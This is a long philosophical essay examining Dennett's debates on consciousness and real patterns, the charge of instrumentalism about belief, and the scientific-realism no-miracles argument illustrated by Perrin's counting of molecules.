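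Copernicans did not deny that the sun *appears* to move. They treated the appearance as a fact and explained it. Dennett's critics say that a pink appearance has the same status, and that nobody can explain an appearance away by saying that it only appears to exist. Rorty's examples show that people can be wrong about the sun and witches, but not that they can be wrong in this way about appearances themselves.

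Rorty's title refers to intrinsic properties, which a thing has independently of its relations to anything else. He thought that explaining all of a thing's causes and effects explains the thing. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett quotes Rorty's remark that Thomas Nagel and John Searle, two defenders of subjective experience, will lose the argument if they accept this. Dennett agreed and offered the slogan "Once you've explained everything that happens, you've explained everything."

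Rorty wanted Dennett to go further. He saw the attack on the Cartesian Theater as part of a larger attack on the idea that inquiry means getting behind appearances to reality. He urged Dennett to stop worrying about realism and to stop distinguishing real objects from "intentional" ones, the things people think about whether or not they exist.

Dennett disagreed with Rorty and gave the example of Belgium's gold, much of which had been in Fort Knox, in Kentucky, since the Second World War. The gold helps the world economy because people believe it is there. If someone secretly moved it, the belief would still help the economy. This is a good reply to Rorty, and it also counts against the idea that "really there" means only "useful to talk about", because talking about the gold in Fort Knox would be as useful as before even though the gold was no longer there.

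### The case for real seeming

Searle makes the simplest objection, which is that feelings are the data a theory of consciousness has to explain, and Dennett denies that they exist. He makes it in *John Searle and Daniel Dennett on Consciousness*, an exchange first published in the *New York Review of Books*. Galen Strawson has also accused Dennett of denying that consciousness exists. *Denialism*, a paper about this charge, quotes Dennett's reply from 2018 that of course it exists, but "it just isn't what most people think it is". Strawson thinks that what Dennett calls consciousness is not consciousness at all.

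Dennett argues against treating experiences as data in addition to people's beliefs about them. His method, heterophenomenology, collects everything people sincerely say about their experience, without assuming that it is all true. Joseph Levine objected that the experiences themselves are the primary data. In *Get Real*, Dennett replies by considering how experiences and beliefs might not match. If you have experiences that you have no beliefs about, you know no more about them than a scientist does. If you have beliefs about experiences that never occurred, a theory has to explain the beliefs, not the experiences. He concludes that the method omits nothing anyone has reason to mention.

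This shows that scientists can collect their evidence neutrally, but it does not settle what the evidence is evidence *of*. When someone correctly believes that a wall looks pink, we can still ask what makes the belief true. Daniel Hutto doubts even that the evidence is neutral. In *Turning hard problems on their heads*, he argues that we cannot describe the data of consciousness either purely from the inside or purely from the outside.

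Dennett's best evidence comes from cases in which people overestimate what is in their own experience. If you walk into a room papered with hundreds of identical photographs of Marilyn Monroe, you seem to see hundreds of sharp Marilyns at once, but your peripheral vision is too poor to tell a Marilyn from a Marilyn-shaped blob. Dennett thinks your brain concludes that there are more of the same, without filling in the pictures. Michael Lockwood, one of his critics, accepted that this is an illusion about experience.

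Another example uses the blind spot, the small area of each eye that detects no light. If a bar that is red at the top and green at the bottom crosses the blind spot, people see a complete bar but cannot say where the colours meet. Dennett suggests the brain may represent a bar with a red top and a green bottom without representing a boundary anywhere. There would then be no fact about where the boundary seems to be, just as there is no fact about whether Shakespeare's Falstaff had a sister. Dennett accepts that an experiment might prove him wrong by finding an effect that depends on the missing detail.

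These examples show that people can be wrong about how things seem to them, but not that there is no pink experience when a wall looks pink. A person can be wrong about how many sharp Marilyns they see and still be right that they see something.

Lockwood also objected that judgments are too thin to be experiences, and imagined someone asking whether an orgasm is merely a judgment. Dennett replied that a judgment in his sense, unlike a short sentence we say to ourselves, might contain so much that "an army of Prousts" could not write it all down. He also counted the disruptive effects of pain as part of what makes it pain. These points make his view more plausible, but an opponent will ask why a judgment should feel like anything, however much it contains.

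Robert Van Gulick argued that there can be facts about experience that no one can detect. A person might experience the still red spot too briefly to form any belief about it. David Rosenthal similarly thought that a sensation could be conscious but too brief to have noticeable effects. Dennett compared this to saying that a man was famous, but so briefly that nobody paid him any attention or remembered him. We would not understand the claim, because being famous consists in having such effects on people.

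The comparison with fame explains Dennett's view well. He thinks consciousness consists in the influence that some information has on the rest of what goes on in the brain, and that it is no more a useful fiction than fame is. But the comparison works as an argument only if consciousness really is like fame. Van Gulick could instead compare it to a spark in an empty room, which is bright for an instant even if it affects nobody.

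A philosophical zombie is physically identical to a normal person and behaves the same way, but has no experience. Levine thinks we can coherently imagine one, which suggests that experience is something beyond the physical. Dennett replied by inventing the zagnet, which is physically identical to a magnet and behaves exactly like one, but is not really a magnet. Nobody takes zagnets seriously, because we have no idea of a magnet beyond what it is made of and what it does. But Levine thinks we do have such an idea of experience, because we have experiences ourselves.

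Ned Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like, from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning and action. If the first can occur without the second, a person might have an experience they cannot report. Dennett replies that an itch cannot be conscious without being conscious *to* someone, so Block must also require some kind of access and say which kind. The part of an anaesthetised monkey's brain that controls its eyes may respond to the edges of coloured shapes, but few people would conclude that the monkey is seeing them.

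Dennett also describes how a snake catches a mouse. It strikes by sight or by sensing heat, follows the dying mouse by smell and finds the head by touch. Even if the mouse dies in full view, the snake searches for it by smell. Dennett asks whether the snake as a whole has access to anything, or whether only its separate parts do. He thought that the kind of integration snakes lack is essential to consciousness, and that humans acquire it partly through language and culture.

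Block finds it obvious that the way things look and smell to us is a basic biological fact and not a product of culture. Dennett's view is hard to accept here, because he was willing to consider that animals and newborn babies might not be conscious, and that animal pain might be real and morally important but unconscious. He was right that we cannot settle this by appealing to what seems obvious. But a test based on reports is least reliable for creatures that cannot make any, so their lack of reports is weak evidence that they feel nothing.

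### Where the exchange stands

Neither side has found an argument the other has to accept. Rorty had predicted this for Dennett and Nagel, and in *Back from the Drawing Board* Dennett said he would settle for that outcome. He wrote that his reasons were meant only for people "who prefer understanding to mystery". That is unfair to Levine, who also wants an explanation but thinks Dennett has left out part of what needs explaining. In the later *Who's On First?*, Dennett attributed much of the dispute to differences in terminology and tactics but accepted that some of it was substantive.

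Dennett's case is strongest where a supposed difference in experience would make no difference even to the person who has it. It is weaker where someone looks at a pink wall and notices how it looks, because there the critics are not relying on anything hidden. Dennett's explanation of this case relies on what the person believes about how the wall looks. He therefore needs an account of belief, and critics have suspected that he regards beliefs, too, as only a convenient way of describing people.

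## Dennett's real patterns and the charge of instrumentalism

A person playing chess against a computer cannot work out what its circuits will do next, but she can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a sensible move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. His recipe, which *The relevance of ontological commitments* (2014) quotes, is to treat a system as a rational agent, work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act on them. We take the physical stance when we predict something from the laws of physics, and the design stance when we assume that a thing will do what its makers intended, as most people do with an alarm clock.

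For Dennett, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour from the intentional stance. His critics charge that this reduces beliefs to a device for keeping track of what people do, which doesn't stand for anything in those people.

Early on, Dennett seemed to accept the charge of instrumentalism. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) quotes his remark that his definition "does not say that intentional systems really have beliefs and desires", only that we can explain and predict their behaviour by ascribing them. When Ned Block suggested that he let people call him an instrumentalist, Dennett agreed. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he called the label a tactical error, and by 1993 his position was "Never again". He still thought that scientists should be instrumentalists about centres of gravity. But traditional instrumentalists put electrons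 "in the same ontological boat as the Equator", and people with an argument against that view assumed that it refuted him too.

Dropping the word does not answer the charge, because it is very easy to attribute beliefs to things. We can predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it thinks it is in the best place in the world and wants to remain there. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) generalises this by proving that, within its mathematical framework, we can always attribute to a system the belief that it must act exactly as it does or fail in its goal. The philosopher Mark Richard raised the lectern problem, and Dennett replied that we learn nothing about a lectern from the intentional stance that we did not already know from the physical stance. With people, we can use the intentional stance to make any number of new predictions on the spot, and most of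 them come true.

### Centres of gravity and lost socks

In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett borrowed Hans Reichenbach's distinction between *illata*, which are things we infer, such as atoms and neutrinos, and *abstracta*, which are abstract objects, such as centres of gravity. A centre of gravity has a position but no mass or colour. If someone sticks chewing gum on the handle of a jug, the jug's centre of gravity jumps to a new point without passing through the points in between. Dennett called a centre of gravity a "theorist's fiction" and thought such fictions have only the properties that a theory gives them. Questions that the theory leaves open have no answer, just as there is no answer to whether Falstaff had a sister.

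In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) classed beliefs as abstract objects rather like centres of gravity, and noted with amusement that critics had attacked the comparison for opposite reasons. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are only useful simplifications, while Fred Dretske objected that they are perfectly real.

Dennett thought it would not help to ask whether abstract objects in general exist. He defined his "lost sock centre" as the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he had ever lost. This point is as well defined as a centre of gravity, and a nominalist who denies that abstract objects exist will reject both. But an engineer can use a lorry's centre of gravity to predict whether the lorry will tip over, while nobody can predict anything from the lost sock centre. Dennett was willing to call centres of gravity real because they help scientists represent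 real forces.

So far, the two differ only in that one is useful, which is what an instrumentalist would say. Dennett needed to describe what in the world makes it useful, and he chose the idea of a pattern.

### Counting the bits

Dennett printed six pictures, which he called frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along every row, producing five black bars. It also changed some of the dots at random. The bars are nearly perfect in one frame, blurred in others and gone in the last.

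To say when the bars are really there, Dennett imagined sending a frame to someone else. The simplest way is to send a bit map, which uses one bit for each of the frame's 900 dots and works whether or not the frame has a pattern. Sending "bars, except at dots 57, 88…" may take fewer bits. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Dennett concluded that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

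A calculation shows why the last clause matters. We can ignore the few bits needed to describe the bars. Picking out one dot from 900 takes log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits. If the program has changed 5 per cent of the dots, there are 45 exceptions, and listing them takes 45 × 9.8 = 441 bits, about half the length of the bit map. If it has changed 25 per cent, there are 225 exceptions, and the list takes 2,205 bits, more than twice the length of the bit map. Yet people can still see the bars with this much noise.

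A list is an inefficient way to record so many exceptions. A better code uses fewer bits for common events than for rare ones. When a quarter of the dots are exceptions, the best code uses 2 bits for each exception and an average of about 0.415 bits for each dot that fits the bars. The total is 225 × 2 + 675 × 0.415, or about 730 bits. At 50 per cent noise, exceptions are as common as dots that fit, so every dot takes one bit and we save nothing.

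| Noise | Exceptions | Bits to list them | Bits with the best code | Bit map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 441 | 258 | 900 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,205 | 730 | 900 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,410 | 900 | 900 |

Someone who knew only how to list exceptions would wrongly conclude that the bars disappear at about 10 per cent noise.

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, illustrates the same point, perhaps by accident, with a smaller example. He compares three descriptions of the string 0110111001101110, counting one bit for each digit in the repeated block and, for simplicity, one for each error. Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 + 10 = 12 bits, repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 + 2 = 10, and copying out the string takes 16. But the string is exactly "01101110" twice, which takes only 8. By Dennett's criterion, that pattern was in the string before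 anyone noticed it.

Dennett argued that we can't cheat by naming a frame "F" and sending one letter, because a code has to work for every possible frame. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ of them, so most of the names would be about as long as the bit map. Very few frames have much of a pattern, because there are far fewer short descriptions than frames. Fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by even ten bits.

We notice the bars easily because our eyes are good at detecting edges. If someone converted the same dots into a string of letters and numbers, we would probably see no pattern, although the data would be just as compressible. Dennett thought creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns we miss.

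### From cells to a chess player

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a better model of how we predict people. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. A cell's state at the next step depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on now. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell will be on. Otherwise it will be off.

Suppose three cells in a row are on and all the others are off. The cell at each end has one neighbour that is on, so it goes off. The middle cell has two and stays on. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three, so they come on. The row has become a column, and at the next step it becomes a row again.

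In Conway's Game of Life, an arrangement of five cells called a glider returns to its original shape after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Someone who recognises a glider on an otherwise empty grid can predict at once that it will be 100 cells further along after 400 steps, while someone who knows only the game's rule has to apply it 400 times. No cell ever moves, so Dennett asked whether gliders really move or whether there is only a changing pattern of cells. Nothing on the grid is hidden, so closer observation could not settle the question.

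Gliders matter for a slightly different reason from the bars. The rule and the starting arrangement of cells determine everything that happens later, so they are already a very short description of the whole history. Adding gliders does not shorten this description, but it can save an enormous amount of calculation. McAllister (2026) reports in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross replaced Dennett's test with one based on logical depth, roughly the amount of calculation needed to get from a short description to the data.

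Streams of gliders can also carry signals, and with enough parts one can build a general-purpose computer and program it to play chess. The computer would need about ten trillion cells. If each were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and anyone far enough away to see all of it would see only a hazy glow. A viewer who guessed that the glow was a computer playing chess could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The prediction might fail, because the program might play badly or a stray glider might break the machine.

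Dennett thought we gain as much when we predict one another. If you throw a brick at someone, you can be confident they will duck, although nobody could work this out by tracing the light to their eyes and the signals through their nerves. He did not count the bits we save by talking about beliefs, as one can for the bars, and it is not clear how anyone would. His evidence for a pattern in human behaviour is that these predictions succeed.

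### Five views of the same pattern

Dennett placed his own "mild realism" in the middle of five views about belief. Jerry Fodor's view is the most realist. He thought that beliefs are sentence-like structures in the brain, and that everyday psychology works because it roughly describes them. Donald Davidson was somewhat more realist than Dennett. Rorty was less realist, since Dennett took him to hold that the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder. Paul Churchland was the least realist, and expected neuroscientists to replace talk of beliefs.

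On Fodor's view, people are like the frames in that noise partly hides an orderly process inside them. Dennett answered with a second set of frames. He began with dots scattered around five centres, thinning out towards the edges. A program then repeatedly chose a random strip three dots high and gave all three dots the colour of the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, although no step in the program drew a bar. Dennett and Churchland suspected that language does something similar to our minds. What happens in a person's brain may be complicated and indefinite, but it has to come out as one sentence or another, so people's beliefs seem more definite than they are.

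This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a clear pattern must have an equally clear cause, but it also shows how little we can learn about causes from the compression criterion. The bar-printing program produced the last of the original frames, which has no bars left, while the second set of frames has bars that no such program printed. To find out whether Fodor was right, scientists would have to look for the underlying process as well as the pattern.

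Against Rorty, Dennett compared everyday psychology with astrology. Both are popular and give people many patterns to see in events, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrological patterns, "only by selling the patterns to others". Rorty could accept this and reply that everyday psychology is just the better tool for prediction. Dennett would ask why it is better. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart shows where the rocks are. Which description works better therefore depends on something that people who share a vocabulary cannot settle by agreement. Dennett later admitted that calling Rorty's view "irrealism" had been unfair.

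Churchland agreed that everyday psychology predicts well, but he expected neuroscientists to find a much better pattern. Dennett accepted that a sufficiently detailed account of the brain would predict more of what now looks like noise. He doubted that people would adopt it, because its calculations would be so long that it would have little advantage over a bit map. His argument is plausible for everyday life, but weaker as a defence of the truth of what we say about beliefs, since engineers can have good practical reasons to keep using a theory they know to be false.

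Some readers thought Dennett's account implied that only the brain, and not beliefs, caused anything. He replied that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power. A restaurant's "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing the sign's colour or typeface will affect the crowd much less than changing what people take it to mean. The example shows causation because the owner can change the sign and see how the crowd responds. Prediction alone would not show this, since a falling barometer predicts a storm but pushing the needle down does not cause one.

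Dennett also defended the intentional stance with a riddle in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A wire connects two black boxes. Pressing one button on the first box turns on a red light at the second, and pressing the other turns on a green light. Scientists can trace every signal through the wire and predict each flash, but the signals are different every time, and the scientists can find nothing that all the red ones have in common. The answer is that each box contains a computer with a large store of facts. One button makes the first computer send a statement it takes to be true, and the other, one it takes to be false. The second computer checks the statement against its own store. So someone who could predict every flash might still be unable to explain the regularity without talking about what the computers take to be true.

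### Two interpretations of Ella

Dennett imagined Jones and Brown describing the same frame of dots and betting on the next dot. Jones describes it as bars with a lot of noise. Brown finds some order in what Jones calls noise, and gives a more complicated description with fewer errors. Brown is right more often, but Jones can calculate faster and place more bets, so both may get rich. Dennett thought there might be no reason to call either pattern more real than the other.

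He then had Brown and Jones interpret a woman named Ella. They attribute broadly similar beliefs and desires to her, but differ on some of them. Suppose each makes 1,000 predictions about her. They make the same prediction 900 times, and 850 of these come true. They disagree the other 100 times, and each is right 50 times. Each is therefore right 900 times in total, and if there is no pattern in who is right when they disagree, neither can use the results to improve.

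In one case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett argued that even if she does, Brown does not necessarily have the better interpretation, because Jones can put his failure down to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett thought two interpretations could be equally good in the long run, with no deeper fact about which of them gave her real beliefs. Choosing between them would be "a matter to be decided on idiosyncratic pragmatic grounds".

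Dennett was building on Quine, who argued that two manuals for translating a language could both fit everything its speakers do and yet conflict, with no fact about which is correct. Davidson accepted this but found it harmless. He compared such schemes to Fahrenheit and Celsius. Water freezes at 32 degrees on one scale and 0 on the other, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. But the formula F = 1.8C + 32 always lets us convert between the scales, so two people with different thermometers have no reason to bet differently on whether a pond will freeze. Brown and Jones do bet differently. Dennett was right that this makes the thermometer a poor comparison, and his own version of indeterminacy is much harder to accept.

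Some interpretations are still worse than others. Suppose someone insists that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, and so did not believe the gun was loaded. If they then have to invent a reason why she thought that, we can reject the interpretation. Dennett also claimed only that ties *could* occur, and only if Fodor was wrong. If beliefs were sentences in the brain, as Fodor held, scientists could in principle read them and see whether Brown or Jones was right. Dennett accepted that a close look at what was happening inside Ella in her last moments would favour Brown. He replied that this would mean abandoning the intentional stance for a more detailed one, and that Brown and Jones had agreed to treat such details as noise. A realist can answer that the details are part of what we want to know when we ask what Ella intended.

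"Bars with 25 per cent noise" and "a finer pattern with 5 per cent noise" can both be true of one frame, but Brown and Jones contradict each other if Brown says that Ella intends to kill herself and Jones says she does not. Dennett can say that both patterns are real, but he cannot say that both men are right about her intention. John Haugeland complained that *Real Patterns* shifted between the reality of a pattern and the reality of its elements, and Dennett admitted that this was "a fair cop". The distinction matters because someone could accept that Ella's behaviour has a real pattern and still regard each belief we attribute to her as a convenient fiction.

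The charge of instrumentalism is strongest here. When two astronomical theories fit the observations equally well, van Fraassen thinks that at most one is true and that we may never know which. Dennett thought that in Ella's case there may be nothing more to know. This is easier to accept about whether she is generous than about whether she has made a particular decision tonight.

### What else believers might need

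In *Get Real*, Dennett replied to Brian McLaughlin and John O'Leary-Hawthorne, who asked what makes it true that someone has beliefs. If behaviour is enough, then a "Blockhead" should have them. This is a machine imagined by Ned Block that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Block expected us to agree that it has no intelligence of its own.

Dennett answered that preparing in advance can be intelligent. Sailors look up calculations that others did long ago. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake composing and memorising witty replies, they would still be his jokes. So if a machine gives witty answers from a table, somebody must have worked them out. This seems right, but it helps the critics as much as Dennett. He admitted that examining the machine might leave us unsure who the intelligent agent was, and in that case its behaviour does not show that the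 beliefs are the machine's.

He also thought philosophers should not worry about such far-fetched cases. People first identified magnets by their power to attract iron, and physicists later discovered the internal alignment that explains it. If someone found a thing that attracted iron without the alignment, Dennett thought physicists would have more important things to worry about than whether to call it a magnet. Similarly, he agreed that nothing with a head full of sawdust could have beliefs, and that a counterexample would threaten his whole theory. He started from behaviour because everyday psychology already predicts it well, and because very different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Two people might recognise the same faces by different methods, and we would still say they have the same beliefs about who is in the room.

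Mark Richard accused Dennett of a "pretty pernicious instrumentalism" and asked how his theory distinguishes beliefs from other states that guide behaviour. Dennett's answer draws on a puzzle by Saul Kripke. Pierre grows up in France and comes to believe, in French, that *Londres* is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours and concludes that London is not pretty, without realising that it is *Londres*. Philosophers have written hundreds of pages about whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. Dennett thought we know exactly what state Pierre is in, and that the only trouble is that we insist on putting it into a list of sentences. For Dennett, talk of beliefs is "a hugely idealized oversimplification", so in odd cases there may be no correct way to apply it.

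Dennett joked that this was his pernicious instrumentalism showing, though he added that he no longer used the word. Biologists have the same problem when they ask whether two kinds of gull are separate species, and they do not conclude that gulls are fictions. The comparison is fair for Pierre, whose situation is unusual, but it is less reassuring about Ella, because Dennett did not think anything about her had to be unusual.

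Georges Rey expected scientists to discover what mental states are, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Dennett called this "hysterical realism" and accepted Rey's name for his own view, "superficialism". He imagined a land where people explain tiredness by things called "fatigues". They think that too many fatigues spoil a person's aim and ask visiting scientists where fatigues go during sleep. A scientist who understood muscles and sleep would have nothing left to discover about fatigues. Dennett thought that many of our words for mental states are more like "fatigue" than like "water". Nobody can tell in advance which words he was right about. The example also seems to favour Churchland, since most of us would say that there are no fatigues.

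### What observers choose

By Dennett's criterion, whether a shorter description exists is a matter of mathematics, and how well it predicts new data is a matter of fact. But people choose how much noise to tolerate and how much calculation to do. An engineer designing a bridge uses Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's because it is easier and the errors are tiny. According to Dennett, evolution has made many of these choices for us by giving us the senses we have. Gładziejewski makes the same distinction between choice and fact. The shortest description is not always the best one for a creature with limited time, but whether the data fit a description is not up to the creature.

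Haugeland thought that Dennett had conflated patterns that someone can recognise with patterns that exist whether or not anyone can recognise them. Dennett replied that any non-random series has a pattern that some possible observer could recognise, even if that observer would have to be as big as the universe. This keeps patterns objective, but it means that the reference to observers adds almost nothing.

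McAllister argues that the criterion fails and that all patterns are equally real. We can write any set of data as a pattern plus whatever is left over, and scientists often divide the same data in several ways. For example, the surface of the sea is about 20 kilometres further from the earth's centre at the equator than at the poles, because the earth rotates. It is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because of differences in gravity. What is noise to someone studying one of these patterns may be evidence to someone studying the other. McAllister concludes that every pattern we could pick out must have a cause in the world.

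That conclusion goes too far. We could write the sea-level data as the outline of Napoleon's face plus a remainder, but the remainder would have to include the same outline in reverse to cancel it out. The face need not come from anything in the sea, just as a £12 bill need not have started at £100 and had £88 taken off. Including the face would also make the description of the data longer, so by Dennett's criterion it is not a real pattern.

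McAllister argues more convincingly that how well a pattern compresses the data depends on the noise around it. A real cause may leave a trace that shortens the description in one experiment but is too faint to do so in another. This is a serious objection to using compression to find out which causes exist, but it doesn't matter if we only want to know which patterns are in the data we have.

The atoms in a crystal can vibrate together in ways that behave like particles, which physicists call quasi-particles. David Wallace's *Everett and Structure* counts these as real by what it calls Dennett's criterion, under which a pattern's existence as a real thing "depends on the usefulness" of theories that include it, and especially on how well they explain and predict. This comes close to making "really there" mean "useful to talk about". Dennett's own version is less open to this reading, because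 a description can be shorter than the bit map even if nobody ever finds it or has any use for it. In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (2024), Wallace now thinks that real patterns are only part of the answer, and that mathematical structure comes before any list of the things that exist.

Gładziejewski applies the idea to perception. He thinks the brain models the world by compressing the signals it gets from the senses, so that a door is a pattern in what we see, hear and feel. If a computer fed exactly the same signals to a brain in a vat, that brain would find the same patterns, and he accepts that its door would therefore be as real as yours. But your door is presumably made of wood, and the other is made of data in a computer. The two brains could compress their signals equally well and still be wrong about what was producing them.

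## The realist case: why usefulness calls for an explanation

Dennett's sailor finds a nautical chart useful because it shows where the rocks are. Realists likewise say that a theory of electrons is useful because it describes electrons that really exist. If the rocks explain why the chart is useful, then for the rocks to exist can't just be for the chart to be useful, because nothing explains itself. Someone who takes "there are electrons" to mean only "it is useful to talk about electrons" therefore gives up the obvious explanation of why such talk is useful.

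J. J. C. Smart illustrated this in 1968 with a sixteenth-century astronomer who believes Copernicus but regards Ptolemy's circles as a calculating device. Mars sometimes seems to stop, move backwards against the stars and then go forwards again. Copernicus explained this by saying that the earth overtakes Mars as both go round the sun. Ptolemy kept the earth still and put Mars on a small circle that rides on a larger one. Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, points out that Ptolemy's small circles for the outer planets all have a period of one year, the time the earth takes to go round the sun. So the Copernican can explain why Ptolemy's device works, whereas an astronomer who regards both theories as devices cannot explain why either works.

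That astronomer might answer that the planets move *as if* Copernicus were right, which only repeats that the theory fits what we see. We explain wet streets by saying that it rained, not by saying that the streets are as they would be if it had rained.

### The no-miracles argument

In 1975 Hilary Putnam wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a ...". According to *Explaining the Success of Science* (2023), Richard Boyd and other realists take success as a sign that theories have identified some of the underlying causes of what we observe. Boyd was especially interested in methods. Scientists rely on accepted theories to design instruments and decide which errors to guard against, and he thought these methods would not work so reliably if the theories were badly wrong.

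This is an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning by which we conclude from scratching in the wall and missing cheese that there is a mouse in the house. Musgrave sets it out roughly as follows:

1. It is reasonable to believe that the best available explanation of a fact is true.
2. A certain theory's predictions about observable things all come true.
3. The best available explanation of this is that the theory is true.
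4. So it is reasonable to believe that the theory is true.

The conclusion is only that it is reasonable to believe there is a mouse. If the noises turn out to come from a loose pipe, that belief was false, but it was still reasonable to hold.

Some success needs no explanation of this kind. Suppose a scientist measures a quantity P twice, getting 3 when another quantity Q is 0 and 10 when Q is 1. She draws a straight line through the two points, P = 7Q + 3. The formula fits both measurements, but only because she used them to construct it. If she then sets Q to 2 and finds that P is 17, as the formula predicts, that success does call for an explanation. Musgrave calls a prediction novel when nobody used the predicted fact to construct the theory.

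Nancy Cartwright suspects that much of the success of physics comes from physicists adjusting their assumptions until the errors cancel out. In Musgrave's joke example, the false law that dogs have two legs and the false assumption that humans are dogs together imply the truth that humans have two legs. A realist therefore needs cases in which nobody could have made such adjustments in advance.

### How Perrin counted molecules

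The best-known case is the work of the French physicist Jean Perrin. By 1900 chemists had used atomic theory to work out the structures of very many compounds and predict their properties. But as Perrin explained in his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter* (1926), this success fixed only the *relative* weights of atoms. If every atom had been a thousand times smaller, the laws of chemistry would have been the same. To find the actual weights, physicists needed Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen or about 2 grams of hydrogen. Estimates from the theory of gases ranged from 40 × 10²² to 120 × 10²².

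Grains of resin in water never stop jiggling, a phenomenon called Brownian motion. Perrin suspected that invisible molecules were knocking the grains about, and that the grains would therefore behave like very large molecules themselves. Air gets thinner with height, and the heavier a gas's molecules are, the faster it thins. Oxygen at 0°C becomes half as dense with every 5 kilometres of height. In one of Perrin's suspensions, the grains became half as numerous with every 6 thousandths of a millimetre. Ignoring the small difference in temperature,

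weight of a grain ÷ weight of an oxygen molecule = 5 km ÷ 0.006 mm ≈ 830 million.

Perrin could find the weight of a grain from its size and density. A resin grain about 0.00075 millimetres across weighs about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams after allowing for its buoyancy in water. An oxygen molecule should then weigh about 5.3 × 10⁻²³ grams, and 32 grams of oxygen should contain about 60 × 10²² molecules. Perrin's most careful measurement of this kind gave 68 × 10²². He spent months separating a kilogram of resin to get a few tenths of a gram of equal-sized grains.

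He also measured how far the grains wandered and how they crowded together, and compared his results with other physicists' work on quite different phenomena.

| What physicists measured | Avogadro's number (× 10²²) |
|---|---|
| Thinning of grains with height | 68 |
| Pressure in crowded suspensions | 62 |
| Chance variations in crowding | 60 |
| Wandering of grains | 64 |
| Rotation of grains | 65 |
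| Blueness of the sky | 65 |
| Electric charge on specks of dust | 61 |
| Helium from radioactive decay | 62–70 |

The rotation result was a novel prediction. Einstein had calculated how fast the grains should turn, but he didn't expect anyone to be able to check this, because a sphere a thousandth of a millimetre across would turn about 8 degrees in a hundredth of a second. Perrin made spheres 13 times as wide. By Einstein's formula, the typical angle they turn in the same time is smaller by a factor of 13 to the power of 1.5, or about 47, which works out at roughly 13 degrees in a minute. Perrin followed the rotation by watching tiny bubbles inside some of the spheres.

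Not every test went so well. *Brownian Motion*, in the Einstein Papers, mentions that Henri's results did not fit Einstein's formula for how far the grains wander, while those of Perrin's student Chaudesaigues in 1908 fitted it very well. A skeptic could suspect that physicists trusted the measurements that came out right. That is a fair worry about any one row of the table, but less plausible for all of them, since people studying the sky or radioactivity did not use resin suspensions.

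Perrin concluded that scientists could accept the "objective reality" of molecules and atoms. Chen and Hricko, in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, think he showed only that matter consists of separate unseen particles, which people can count. They argue that he used Einstein's theory and the theory of gases to *calculate* the number, so the number cannot confirm those theories. That seems too strict, since a badly mistaken theory would be unlikely to give the same answer as a measurement of radioactivity. But they are right that we could learn how many molecules there are without learning much about what molecules are like.

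### Does the argument assume what it should prove?

Larry Laudan and Arthur Fine objected that the no-miracles argument is circular. Anti-realists doubt that the best explanation of what we observe is a good guide to what we can't observe, and realists defend this kind of inference by using it. Van Fraassen accepts that there is a mouse in the wall. But a mouse is observable, so for him "there is a mouse" and "everything observable is as if there were a mouse" amount to the same thing. With electrons, he would accept only that everything observable is as if there were electrons.

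Musgrave replies that nobody can limit the inference in this way, because the as-if claim explains nothing and so cannot be the best explanation. Van Fraassen can avoid this objection by giving up inference to the best explanation altogether. Musgrave also admits that no evidence could ever favour a theory over its as-if version, since the two make the same predictions. That is a big concession to someone who wants to know what the evidence supports, but he thinks we should prefer the theory simply because it explains more.

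Giving up the inference also makes it harder to justify ordinary beliefs about the past. In the nineteenth century, Philip Gosse proposed that God created the world in 4004 BC exactly as if the geologists' long history had happened. No fossil could disprove this. Dinosaurs were large animals that anyone present could have seen, so van Fraassen cannot set them aside as unobservable. If he believes in them, he has chosen between two accounts that fit all the evidence we have. He can say that rationality permits this choice without requiring it, but most people think it would be unreasonable to accept Gosse's theory.

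Van Fraassen explained the success of science as a result of selection. Scientists discard theories that fail, so the ones we still have are successful, just as the mice we see today descend from mice that ran away from cats. This explains why so few of our current theories fail, but not why any particular theory works.

*The No-Miracles Argument for Realism* raises another objection. Scientists sometimes refuse to accept a proposed explanation even though nothing contradicts it, and the paper argues that "theories in mature sciences are typically approximately true" is an explanation of this sort. If so, realists who admire scientific reasoning should not accept it either. This objection applies to a claim about science as a whole, not to Perrin's conclusion, which scientists themselves accepted.

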